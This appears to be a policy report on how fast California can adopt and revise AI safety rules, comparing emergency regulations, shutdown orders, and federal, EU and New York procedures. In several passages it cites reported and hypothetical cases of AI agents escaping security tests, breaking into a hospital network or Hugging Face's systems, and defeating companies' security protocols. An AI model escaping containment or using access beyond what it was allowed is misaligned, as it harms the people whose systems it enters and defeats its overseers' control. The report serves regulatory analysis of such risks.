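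Their opponents fear that early standards will be bad. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the conservative think tank AEI, argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI is changing too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. Business groups have made a related complaint about rules on automated decisions, and the California Chamber of Commerce has accused the privacy board of rushing. The federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI partly because it fears that overregulation will discourage development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

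Bailey's point is a good argument against writing a particular test into a regulation, since the test could be obsolete within a year. It is a much weaker argument against requiring outside testing or a plan for shutting down a dangerous model, because those duties don't depend on what the latest model can do. The state could impose them before settling which tests are best.

The state must also weigh how easily it could undo each kind of mistake. It can repeal a useless standard, though developers will have lost time and money by then. If it waits too long and a model causes a catastrophe, no later rule can reverse the harm. For the most severe risks, this favors acting before the evidence is complete.

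But the argument assumes that the state will correct its mistakes, and the eight-year ban on heavy self-driving trucks shows that it may not do so soon. Companies have reason to fear that a poor AI standard would stay in force long after its flaws became clear. An early standard would be easier to defend if the agency could revise it quickly.

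## Which faster routes does California law already allow?

The regular procedure takes six months or more, but California agencies don't always have to use it. An agency can adopt a temporary emergency regulation in under three weeks. The Legislature can shorten the procedure for a particular subject or exempt a rule from it, and an agency can write a regulation that needs few amendments. The state can also issue an order to a single company, which doesn't count as a regulation. Most of these routes save time by cutting the public's chance to comment, OAL's legal review, or both.

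### Emergency regulations

Section 11342.545 of the Government Code defines an emergency as a situation that "calls for immediate action to avoid serious harm" to public health, safety, peace or general welfare. An agency must write a finding of emergency that describes specific facts, and must show by substantial evidence that the rule is needed and addresses only that emergency. Under section 11346.1, as published by Counsel Stack, a finding based only on convenience, expediency, general public need or speculation is not enough.

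At least five working days before submitting an emergency rule to the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), the agency must send the text and its finding of emergency to everyone who has asked for its rulemaking notices. According to OAL's *What is the emergency rulemaking process*, OAL then posts a notice online, and the public has five calendar days to send comments directly to OAL, with a copy to the agency. The agency doesn't have to answer them. OAL must decide within ten calendar days, and the rule usually takes effect as soon as OAL files it with the Secretary of State.

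The dates below assume that the agency sends its notice on Monday, January 4, 2027, and submits the rule at the first opportunity. They also assume that OAL approves the rule on the last day of its review period.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Agency sends out the text and the finding | January 4, 2027 |
| Agency submits the rule, and OAL posts it | January 11 |
| Comments close | January 16 |
| OAL approves the rule, which takes effect | January 21 |
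| Rule expires if the agency does nothing more | July 20 |
| Latest expiry after two readoptions | January 16, 2028 |

The emergency rule takes effect after 17 days, compared with 184 for the simple rule in the earlier calendar. If the danger is so immediate that waiting for comments would be against the public interest, the agency can skip the advance notice and OAL can skip the comment period. Capitol Weekly's *Emergency Rulemaking in California* explains that the agency must then offer substantial evidence that serious harm is likely during the notice period.

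OAL has less time to review an emergency rule but applies the same six standards, so an emergency rule about "dangerous cyber capability" that never defined the phrase would probably fail, as an ordinary one would. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11349.6*, OAL must also disapprove an emergency rule if the situation isn't an emergency.

Courts have been more lenient about what counts as an emergency, according to Capitol Weekly. In *Schenley Affiliated Brands Corp. v. Kirby* (1971), which predates OAL, a court left the question mainly to the agency. In *Doe v. Wilson* (1997), a court allowed emergency regulations to stop the state from spending money in ways that violated federal law, so an emergency does not have to involve physical danger.

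### Making the rule permanent

An emergency regulation lasts 180 days. OAL can approve two readoptions of up to 90 days each, but only if the agency has made substantial progress toward a permanent rule. To keep the rule, the agency must complete the regular notice and comment procedure and send OAL the file before the emergency version expires. The emergency version stays in force during OAL's 30-working-day review. If the agency misses the deadline, a new rule is repealed and an amended rule returns to its earlier wording.

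That is a tight schedule for an AI standard. In the earlier calendar, a simple rule took 98 days from filing the notice to submitting the file. If the standard counted as a major regulation and wasn't on the agency's yearly list, the agency would also have to send its economic study to the Department of Finance 90 days before the notice. The total would be 188 days, eight more than the first term, even with the study ready on the first day. The privacy agency needed about eight and a half months for the same steps.

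The public eventually gets 45 days to comment, but by then companies have already spent money complying. A developer that has built a new testing system has less reason to oppose the rule that required it, and a safety group may find that the temporary rule has become the starting point for the permanent one.

An agency can complete the regular steps, including the full comment period, and then file the rule as an emergency rule. OAL checks the emergency finding within ten days and reviews the whole file within 30, ordering repeal if the rule fails. In the earlier calendar, the agency sent its file to OAL on April 6, and the rule took effect on July 1. The rule could have been in force by April 16 if a real emergency had arisen by April 6 and the agency had given its five days' notice while finishing the file.

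In 2020 the California Office of Administrative Law (OAL) used the emergency route itself. Newsom had ordered Californians to stay at home on March 19, but most agencies still sent OAL paper documents because its rules gave them no clear way to file electronically. In its *Notice of Proposed Emergency Action* (2020), OAL found that this gap was an emergency because handling paper could spread the coronavirus. It planned to submit the emergency rule, in effect to itself, on June 25. The rule took effect on July 6, according to the history note in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 1 § 52*. The formal review was quick, but the rule still came 109 days after the stay-at-home order.

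### Would an AI incident qualify?

Even an emergency regulation requires a statute that gives the agency power over the subject, and no agency today has the power to set safety standards for frontier models. The examples below assume that the Legislature has given that power to the Office of Emergency Services.

Suppose a developer reports that its AI agent escaped from a security test, broke into a hospital's network and interrupted care. The office learns that three other companies run the same test on the same software. An emergency regulation suspending such tests until developers cut the tests' internet access would probably qualify, because the office could point to a specific event and serious harm, and the rule would only prevent a repeat. If the office instead used the incident to set testing standards for all frontier models, OAL could object that the rule went beyond the emergency.

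A worrying test result is a harder case, such as an evaluator finding that a new model can take over a simulated power grid. The definition covers action to avoid harm, so the office wouldn't have to wait for a blackout. But it would need evidence that the danger was real and close, such as signs that attackers were already using the model. Without that evidence, the finding might count as speculation.

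The state would also struggle to claim surprise if it now adopted an emergency rule against AI escapes in general, because it has known about the risk for months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the breach in August as a "warning shot". In his September order, Newsom cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols, and in November his office referred to "dozens of recent incidents".

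The law doesn't forbid emergency rules about known risks. If an agency knew about the problem early enough to use the regular procedure, it must give facts explaining why it didn't. An agency that had only just received its power to regulate would have a good explanation. If that power began on January 1, 2028, the agency could fairly say in February that it had not had time. By autumn it would struggle to say so, since a simple regulation takes about six months. An urgency statute, which takes effect immediately, doesn't by itself prove that the agency needs to act immediately.

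A known risk can still become an emergency if something changes. If agents that used to escape in one of every thousand tests began escaping in one of every ten, the agency could base its finding on that increase. It would need a record of the earlier rate, which is another reason to collect incident reports.

SB 53 keeps those reports confidential, which makes a finding of emergency harder to write because the finding must contain specific facts that the public can read. The office would have to describe the incident without disclosing the report's confidential contents, or get the facts from another source.

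The incident reports may also arrive late. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists current deadlines of 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours for imminent public threats. If a company used all 15 days and the emergency procedure took another 17, the rule might arrive 32 days after the incident. Newsweek reports that the November recommendations would cut the ordinary deadline to 48 hours, which would reduce the total to 19 days.

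The Government Operations Agency couldn't use the emergency route just to meet the governor's May 2027 deadline for its AI verification criteria. Finishing on time is a matter of convenience, and nobody faces immediate harm because the state hasn't yet designated any verifiers.

### Statutes that shorten or waive the procedure

The Legislature can prevent disputes over whether an emergency exists by declaring one in a statute. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 116377* does this for regulations that carry out amendments to the state's drinking water law. It treats the first version and one readoption as emergencies and exempts both from review by OAL, which only files and publishes them. They last for no more than 180 days. Public.Law's *Water Code section 8709* also declares an emergency in advance but doesn't exempt the regulations from OAL's review.

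Lawmakers could use either model for the first baseline AI standards. The drinking water model is slightly faster, but nobody outside the agency would check the rule before it bound companies. The 26 clarity failures listed for the state's fuel rules suggest how much could go wrong without that check. OAL's emergency review takes at most ten days, so keeping it seems well worth the delay.

The corrections department can act even faster. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, it can put a policy into effect once it determines in writing that there is imminent danger. It then has 10 working days to mail the determination to the Legislature and to people who have asked for its notices. The policy lapses after 15 calendar days unless the department files an emergency regulation. A similar clause for AI would let the state impose a precaution on every developer on the day of an incident,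 then take about two weeks to write the justification.

The Legislature can also exempt a rule from the California APA. Data brokers, companies that sell personal information about people they don't deal with directly, must pay a fee to the state's privacy agency. *Civil Code section 1798.99.87*, as published by Public.Law, exempts the regulations that set this fee, but the agency's other data broker rules must go through the APA's procedure. When the California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules for a state platform on which people can ask data brokers to delete their information, it stated in its notice that the fees in the package were exempt. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Laws and regulations* lists fee regulations completed in January 2024, December 2024 and December 2025.

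The exemption also spares the agency from defending the amount to OAL, the step at which the $100 fee for health payment data failed. A similar exemption could let an agency change SB 53's computing threshold. A company that objected to the new number would have no right to a written answer, but the Legislature could limit the damage, for instance by forbidding the agency to cut the threshold by more than half in a year. Exempting a whole set of safety standards would be much riskier, because an agency can make many more kinds of mistakes in a long text than in one number.

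A governor can't normally grant such an exemption, since only legislation can displace the California APA. A governor can suspend some procedural statutes during a declared state of emergency, but OAL noted in 2020 that Newsom's pandemic orders had left the APA's requirements "largely unchanged".

Newsom's planned December order would let agencies fast-track new AI regulations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). Agencies can draft text, meet with companies and start economic studies before the bills pass. But they can't start the 45-day comment period until a statute authorizes the rule, because the notice of proposed action must cite that statute. An early start could still save a lot of time, as the privacy agency's long preparation suggests.

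### Rules that need fewer amendments

An agency can also reduce delay by writing a regulation that doesn't have to change every time AI does.

| Design | What an update requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dated edition of an outside standard | A new rulemaking | The old edition binds companies in the meantime |
| Outside standard with automatic updates | Nothing from the state | People outside state government change California law |
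| Duty to follow a process | Nothing from the state | The public can't comment on the tests companies choose |
| Formula that adjusts a number | Nothing from the state | The number goes wrong if the trend changes |
| Number that an agency may change without rulemaking | An agency decision | No right to comment, and no OAL review |
| Expiry date | A new rulemaking | A useful rule may lapse |

OAL generally requires a regulation to cite a dated edition of an outside standard, as it did for the HyCap model. Its own rules once named the January 2013 version of Form 400, the cover sheet for regulatory filings. In October 2019 the Department of General Services revised the form to make it accessible to people with disabilities. The form's content didn't change, but OAL had to amend its regulation to correct the date.

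An agency can make a correction like that without public comment, as a change without regulatory effect, but it can't adopt a new edition of an AI testing standard this way if the edition requires companies to run different tests. The Legislature could pass a statute that adopts every future edition automatically, but opponents might argue that it had unlawfully given its power to a private body. A regulation could instead let each developer choose between the 2027 edition and any later one. Companies could then use better tests immediately, although OAL might object that nobody in the state had reviewed them.

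A duty of process avoids this problem because the company chooses the test. The agency still has to make the duty clear enough for OAL to approve. "A developer must conduct adequate testing" would probably fail. A rule would have a better chance if it required an independent tester to attempt specific harms, such as breaking into a hospital network, and to publish the method and results.

A law can have some numbers update automatically. According to ETO's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the dollar amounts in SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, would have risen with inflation every year without any agency decision.

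A formula could do the same for computing power. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as one estimate suggests, a regulation could cut a threshold of 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25 after 16 months and 2.5 × 10^25 after 32. The agency would have to justify the formula only once, and companies could plan years ahead. But if efficiency improved more slowly than expected, the rule would cover less capable models than the agency intended.

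Review dates are weaker than expiry dates because a review, such as the yearly one in SB 53, changes nothing unless someone acts on it. An expiry date forces the agency to act, but a company that disliked the rule would benefit from any delay. It might be better to require the agency to publish a notice of proposed action by a fixed date each year, even if it proposed no change. The old rule would stay in force, and the public could argue each year that it was out of date.

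SB 813 requires criteria for AI verifiers to be posted online and revised regularly. This is quick only if revisions can skip the regular rulemaking procedure, which they probably can't. The Legislature could expressly exempt them while still requiring, for example, 30 days of online comment and a written explanation. Each revision would then take about a month or two, and outsiders could still catch mistakes.

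### Orders to one company

The proposed emergency shutdown would be an order to one company, so neither the comment procedure nor OAL's review would apply to it. The 45-day comment period exists because a general rule affects people the agency has never met. When an order is based on one company's conduct, that company is the party that most needs a hearing.

A different part of the Administrative Procedure Act covers emergency decisions against particular parties. Under section 11460.30, in FindLaw's text, an agency may issue one only when an immediate danger to public health, safety or welfare requires immediate action. The order must be temporary and do only what is necessary to prevent the danger. Section 11460.40 requires the agency, where practicable, to first give the company notice and a chance to be heard, which can be by telephone. The order must include a brief explanation and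 takes effect when the agency issues it. The agency must then begin a fuller proceeding within ten days, and the company can go to court without waiting for it.

If the Office of Emergency Services learned on a Monday morning that a model was breaking into outside systems, an official could call the developer, hear its side that afternoon and order the model offline that evening. On Tuesday the developer could ask a judge to lift the order. By Thursday of the following week, the office would have to start a proceeding on whether the danger justified a longer shutdown.

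However, section 11460.20 lets an agency use these powers only after it adopts a regulation defining when it will issue emergency decisions and what it may order. An agency without one might have to spend six months on rulemaking, or adopt an emergency regulation, before it could shut anything down. The Legislature can avoid this delay by writing the shutdown procedure into the statute. Constitutional due process would still require a prompt hearing for the company, though in a real emergency the hearing can usually come after the order.

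Without a shutdown power, the state's main tool against a single company is a lawsuit. Newsweek reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. A court can order a company to change its behavior, but the state first has to build a case, and this suit came months after the breach.

Newsweek also reports that the November recommendations describe the shutdown power as layered interventions instead of a single switch. This would make orders easier to defend, since the agency may do only what is necessary. If cutting a model's internet access would stop the danger, an order to shut it down completely might go too far. The recommendations would also have companies prepare verified protocols for containing their models. Requiring every developer to prepare one would take a regulation or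 a statute, while telling one developer to use its protocol would be an order.

A sudden shutdown would hurt the model's other users. A hospital that relies on the model to sort urgent test results, for example, would have no right to a hearing beforehand, even though the shutdown could harm its patients. Lawmakers could require the office to consider such effects and allow exceptions for critical services.

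An order also applies only to what the company controls. If the company has released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, shutting down its own service won't stop other people from running copies they have downloaded.

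## How do other governments make and update AI rules?

California's procedure combines a 45-day comment period, written answers to objections and a legal review by an office that did not write the rule. The federal government, the European Union (EU) and New York each lack at least one of these. All three have set rules for the most advanced AI models since 2024.

### Federal notice and comment

The federal Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most rules that federal agencies make. Under section 553, an agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, takes written comments, and publishes the final rule with a concise explanation. The Act sets no minimum comment period. President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 calls for at least 60 days in most cases, but agencies often allow 30. A final rule ordinarily takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days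 for a major rule, to give Congress time to consider overturning it.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, allowed the shorter period, 30 days, for comments on a proposed AI rule. The rule would have required companies planning to train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the government every quarter. BIS had not finished the rule by January 20, 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

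The main outside check on federal rules is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA reviews significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before it makes them final. Each review can take up to 90 days, with a possible extension. OIRA's staff consider whether a rule's benefits justify its costs and whether it fits the president's priorities, while OAL's lawyers consider whether a rule is legal, clear and supported by evidence.

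Suppose both offices reviewed the invented rule that required an outside security review for any AI model scoring 40 percent or more on CyberTest. OAL would ask whether developers could understand the rule and why the agency chose 40 percent. OIRA would ask whether the security reviews were worth their cost, and could press the agency to raise the threshold to 60 percent, which OAL is not allowed to do.

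Presidents can also change OIRA's review more easily than governors can change OAL's, because OIRA's rests on executive orders. In early 2025 Trump ordered agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one, and extended OIRA's review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. A statute sets OAL's standards, so a governor can't change them without the Legislature, though the governor can overrule individual OAL decisions on appeal.

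### The AI chip export rule

Federal agencies can sometimes issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before they collect comments. It resembles a California emergency regulation but does not expire automatically. An agency normally needs good cause to skip the comment period, but a 2018 law exempts export controls from that requirement.

BIS used this route for the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which set worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It announced the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. Most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import, and countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, remained almost entirely cut off.

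The rule would also have required companies to get a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, which anyone could already download. The threshold for needing a license would therefore have risen as open models improved, without BIS amending the rule. This was an unusual attempt to keep a threshold from becoming outdated, though companies would have had to agree on which open model was the most powerful.

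The rule appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and public comments were due the same day. The 120-day comment period was much longer than California requires, but BIS had already issued the rule, so comments could only influence later changes to it.

On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The Trump administration then negotiated chip sales with individual governments, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The rule lasted 118 days from publication, and its main requirements never applied.

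BIS withdrew the rule because a new president opposed the policy, not because it had skipped prior comment. The change of president also ended the BIS reporting proposal, which had gone through a comment period. But skipping prior comment made the withdrawal much easier. An agency that wants to repeal an ordinary final rule must usually propose the repeal, take comments and give a court good reasons, as the Supreme Court held in 1983 in a case about car safety (*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*). BIS didn't have to do any of this, because the exemption that let it impose the rule without prior comment also covered withdrawing it.

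This kind of speed hurts even companies that dislike the rule, since some will have prepared for a requirement that never takes effect. California regulations are harder to abandon because an agency generally has to go through the California APA again to repeal one. Exempting AI standards from the procedure by statute would remove that protection too, unless the Legislature required notice and comment for repeals.

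### The EU's adjustable threshold

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, since August 2, 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

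The Act also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to change the threshold when technology makes it outdated, for example because training has become more efficient. The Commission does this by "delegated act", a legal instrument that amends technical parts of a law without a new law. It can add benchmarks and other indicators in the same way, so it can change what is measured as well as the threshold number. California's expert group recommended the same flexibility in 2025.

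The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. Under its own guidelines, it normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback, but it doesn't have to answer each objection. After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. They can reject it but can't amend it. They can end the wait early by both telling the Commission that they won't object.

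The feedback and objection periods together take about four months, or about seven with an extension. The whole process takes longer because the Commission also has to draft the act and consider the feedback. The EU's route is therefore not obviously faster than a simple California rulemaking, which takes about six months. The main difference is that the EU, unlike California, has already delegated the power to change the threshold.

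The EU's system also gives elected politicians a veto without requiring them to approve each change. California's SB 986 would have required a vote on most major regulations. In the EU, a change can take effect if Parliament and the Council don't object, so updating an uncontroversial threshold need not take up legislators' time. They can also revoke the delegated power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes this.

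A computing threshold will miss some dangerous models, however often the Commission revises it. The AI Act therefore lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities, training data and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it may have overlooked. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and a designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

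In this design, officials use computing power as a first filter and decide the difficult cases one model at a time. SB 53 gives no California agency similar authority.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms. To fill in the details, the Commission's AI Office organized the drafting of a code of practice and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups.

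| Step | Date | Time for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Opening meeting | September 30, 2024 | |
| First draft | November 14, 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 | 27 days |
| Third draft | March 11, 2025 | 19 days |
| Final code | July 10, 2025 | |

The process took 283 days and missed the Act's deadline of May 2, 2025, by ten weeks. Participants had about 60 days in total to comment, the same as the California minimum for a rule with one revision, but those days were spread over three drafts, the first of them quite rough. A California agency takes comments on a nearly finished text, and each later round covers only the changes. For a subject as new as tests for dangerous AI abilities, comments on several early drafts are probably more useful than a long comment period on a late draft.

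Signing the code is voluntary. Signing and following it is an accepted way for a company to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and companies that don't sign must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires companies to identify risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, set their own levels of acceptable risk, and evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. Requiring "state-of-the-art" methods instead of particular tests keeps the code from going out of date when researchers invent a better test. In a California regulation, OAL might find the phrase unclear, since it once objected that doctors couldn't tell what counted as a "secure" email system.

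A California agency could organize the drafting of a similar code, but the code would be an underground regulation if the agency treated any departure from it as a violation. Even a general statement that companies can comply by following the code would carry some risk under the *Tidewater* test, because it would interpret the law for a whole class of companies.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies had a year to follow the code before then. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has been less successful with its technical standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards were so late that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties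 that depended on them.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the US law most similar to SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that made it more like California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

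The negotiations removed one of the bill's strongest duties, a ban on releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI had praised the earlier version for including it. The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes as S. 8828, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks and follow it, as in California.

New York gave its regulator more power than California did. The Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and section 1429 lets the office adopt regulations to implement the Act "as needed". The office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, for instance on what companies learn after a safety incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no power to add such requirements.

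Suppose both states wanted every developer to submit a follow-up report 30 days after an AI agent escaped from a test and injured someone. New York's office could probably require this by regulation, but California would need a new statute.

New York's office can't decide which companies the law covers. The Act itself sets the computing and revenue thresholds, which match SB 53's, and defines a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends, but only the legislature can adopt them. It's also unclear whether the office can require new kinds of safeguards. Hochul has suggested that the state could look into an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Nothing in the Act requires developers to be able to shut a model down, so a regulation demanding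 this would have little to implement.

The office, known as DIGIT, gained its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. It opened a registration portal for developers on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register by then. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and they share the office's running costs.

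### How New York makes a regulation

New York gives the public longer to comment than California does. Agencies must accept comments for at least 60 days on a proposed rule and 45 days on a revised one, according to the New York State Register (2026). If DIGIT had proposed a regulation the day after it opened its portal, the comment period would still have been open when the Act took effect.

No New York office has OAL's power to stop a regulation, though a commission of legislators can examine rules and object to them. New York also has no quarterly effective dates, so a rule can take effect when the Register publishes notice of its adoption.

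These differences roughly cancel out. With one revision and two weeks of agency work after each comment period, a New York rule would take 133 days from publication to adoption, plus the time it takes to print the notices in the Register. The equivalent steps took 174 days in the earlier calendar for a simple California rule. Public comment takes up 105 of the days in New York but only 60 in California, where much of the rest goes to legal review and waiting.

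In New York, too, writing a rule takes longer than the formal steps alone. In May 2025 the state enacted a law on "buy now, pay later" loans, and the Department of Financial Services had to write the regulations. The department asked for information that July, circulated a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed the rules on July 15, 2026, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*. That was 14 months after the law passed, with the 60-day comment period still to come. The department knows consumer lending well, but its new AI office will have to learn its subject as it goes.

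The lending law doesn't take effect until the department adopts its regulations, so any delay in writing them also delays the law. The RAISE Act's main duties start on a fixed date whether or not DIGIT has written any rules. A fixed date is better for AI safety, as long as the statute is clear enough for companies to follow without a regulation.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

A state regulation can't remain in force without the statute behind it, and federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states whose laws conflict with that policy, according to Spangler. Government Technology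 reported that states that don't comply could lose federal broadband money.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the order hasn't stopped other states from legislating. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, whose law starts in 2027. CSIS also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A federal regulation can displace state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject, but Congress hasn't given any agency general power over AI models. EPIC, the privacy group that criticized California's rules on automated decisions, goes a little too far in arguing that no president or agency can cancel a state law, and it has contested every federal move since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State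 AI*, 2026).

The task force would therefore have to persuade a court that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. One likely argument is that California is regulating business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023 in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, upholding California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farms in other states raised most of the pigs. An AI standard that applied to models used in California would have a good defense on the same basis. SB 27's proposed limit on the computing power a company uses for research might be more vulnerable if the company's data centers were outside California.

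Under article III, section 3.5, of the California constitution, a state agency can't refuse to enforce a statute on the ground that federal law forbids enforcement unless an appellate court has ruled that federal law does. So the Government Operations Agency couldn't drop its work under SB 813 just because the Justice Department had objected to it. But the litigation could slow a rulemaking, since agency lawyers would want to see the court's ruling before settling the text.

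Congress could override the states much more effectively. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

If Congress passed it with that scope, the effect on each California rule would depend on what the rule regulates. SB 53 and the proposed baseline standards regulate companies as model developers, so they would be most at risk. The privacy agency's and the Civil Rights Council's rules apply to businesses that use software to make decisions about people, so they would be more likely to survive. SB 813 is harder to classify because it deals with the outside firms that assess AI systems.

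A three-year override would also be hard to recover from. An agency halfway through a rulemaking would probably miss the one-year deadline for sending its file to OAL and have to publish a new notice when the override ended. Its test results would be for three-year-old models. Trump's critics and supporters disagree about whether that would be a loss. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation, while Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

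### The four systems compared

| | California | Federal government | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | State agency | Federal agency | Commission, or independent experts for the code of practice | State agency |
| Time for comment | At least 45 days, then 15 for revisions | No fixed minimum, normally 30 to 60 days | Normally four weeks for a delegated act | At least 60 days, then 45 for revisions |
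| Outside review | OAL, on legality | OIRA, on costs and benefits | Parliament and Council, which can object within three months | Legislative commission, which can't block a rule |
| Updating a computing threshold | New statute, under SB 53 | New rule, if a statute gives an agency the power | Delegated act | New statute, under the RAISE Act |
| Recent example | Automated-decision rules, 405 days from notice to legal force | Chip export rule, dropped 118 days after publication | Code of practice, 283 days from first meeting to final text | Lending rules, 14 months from statute to formal proposal |
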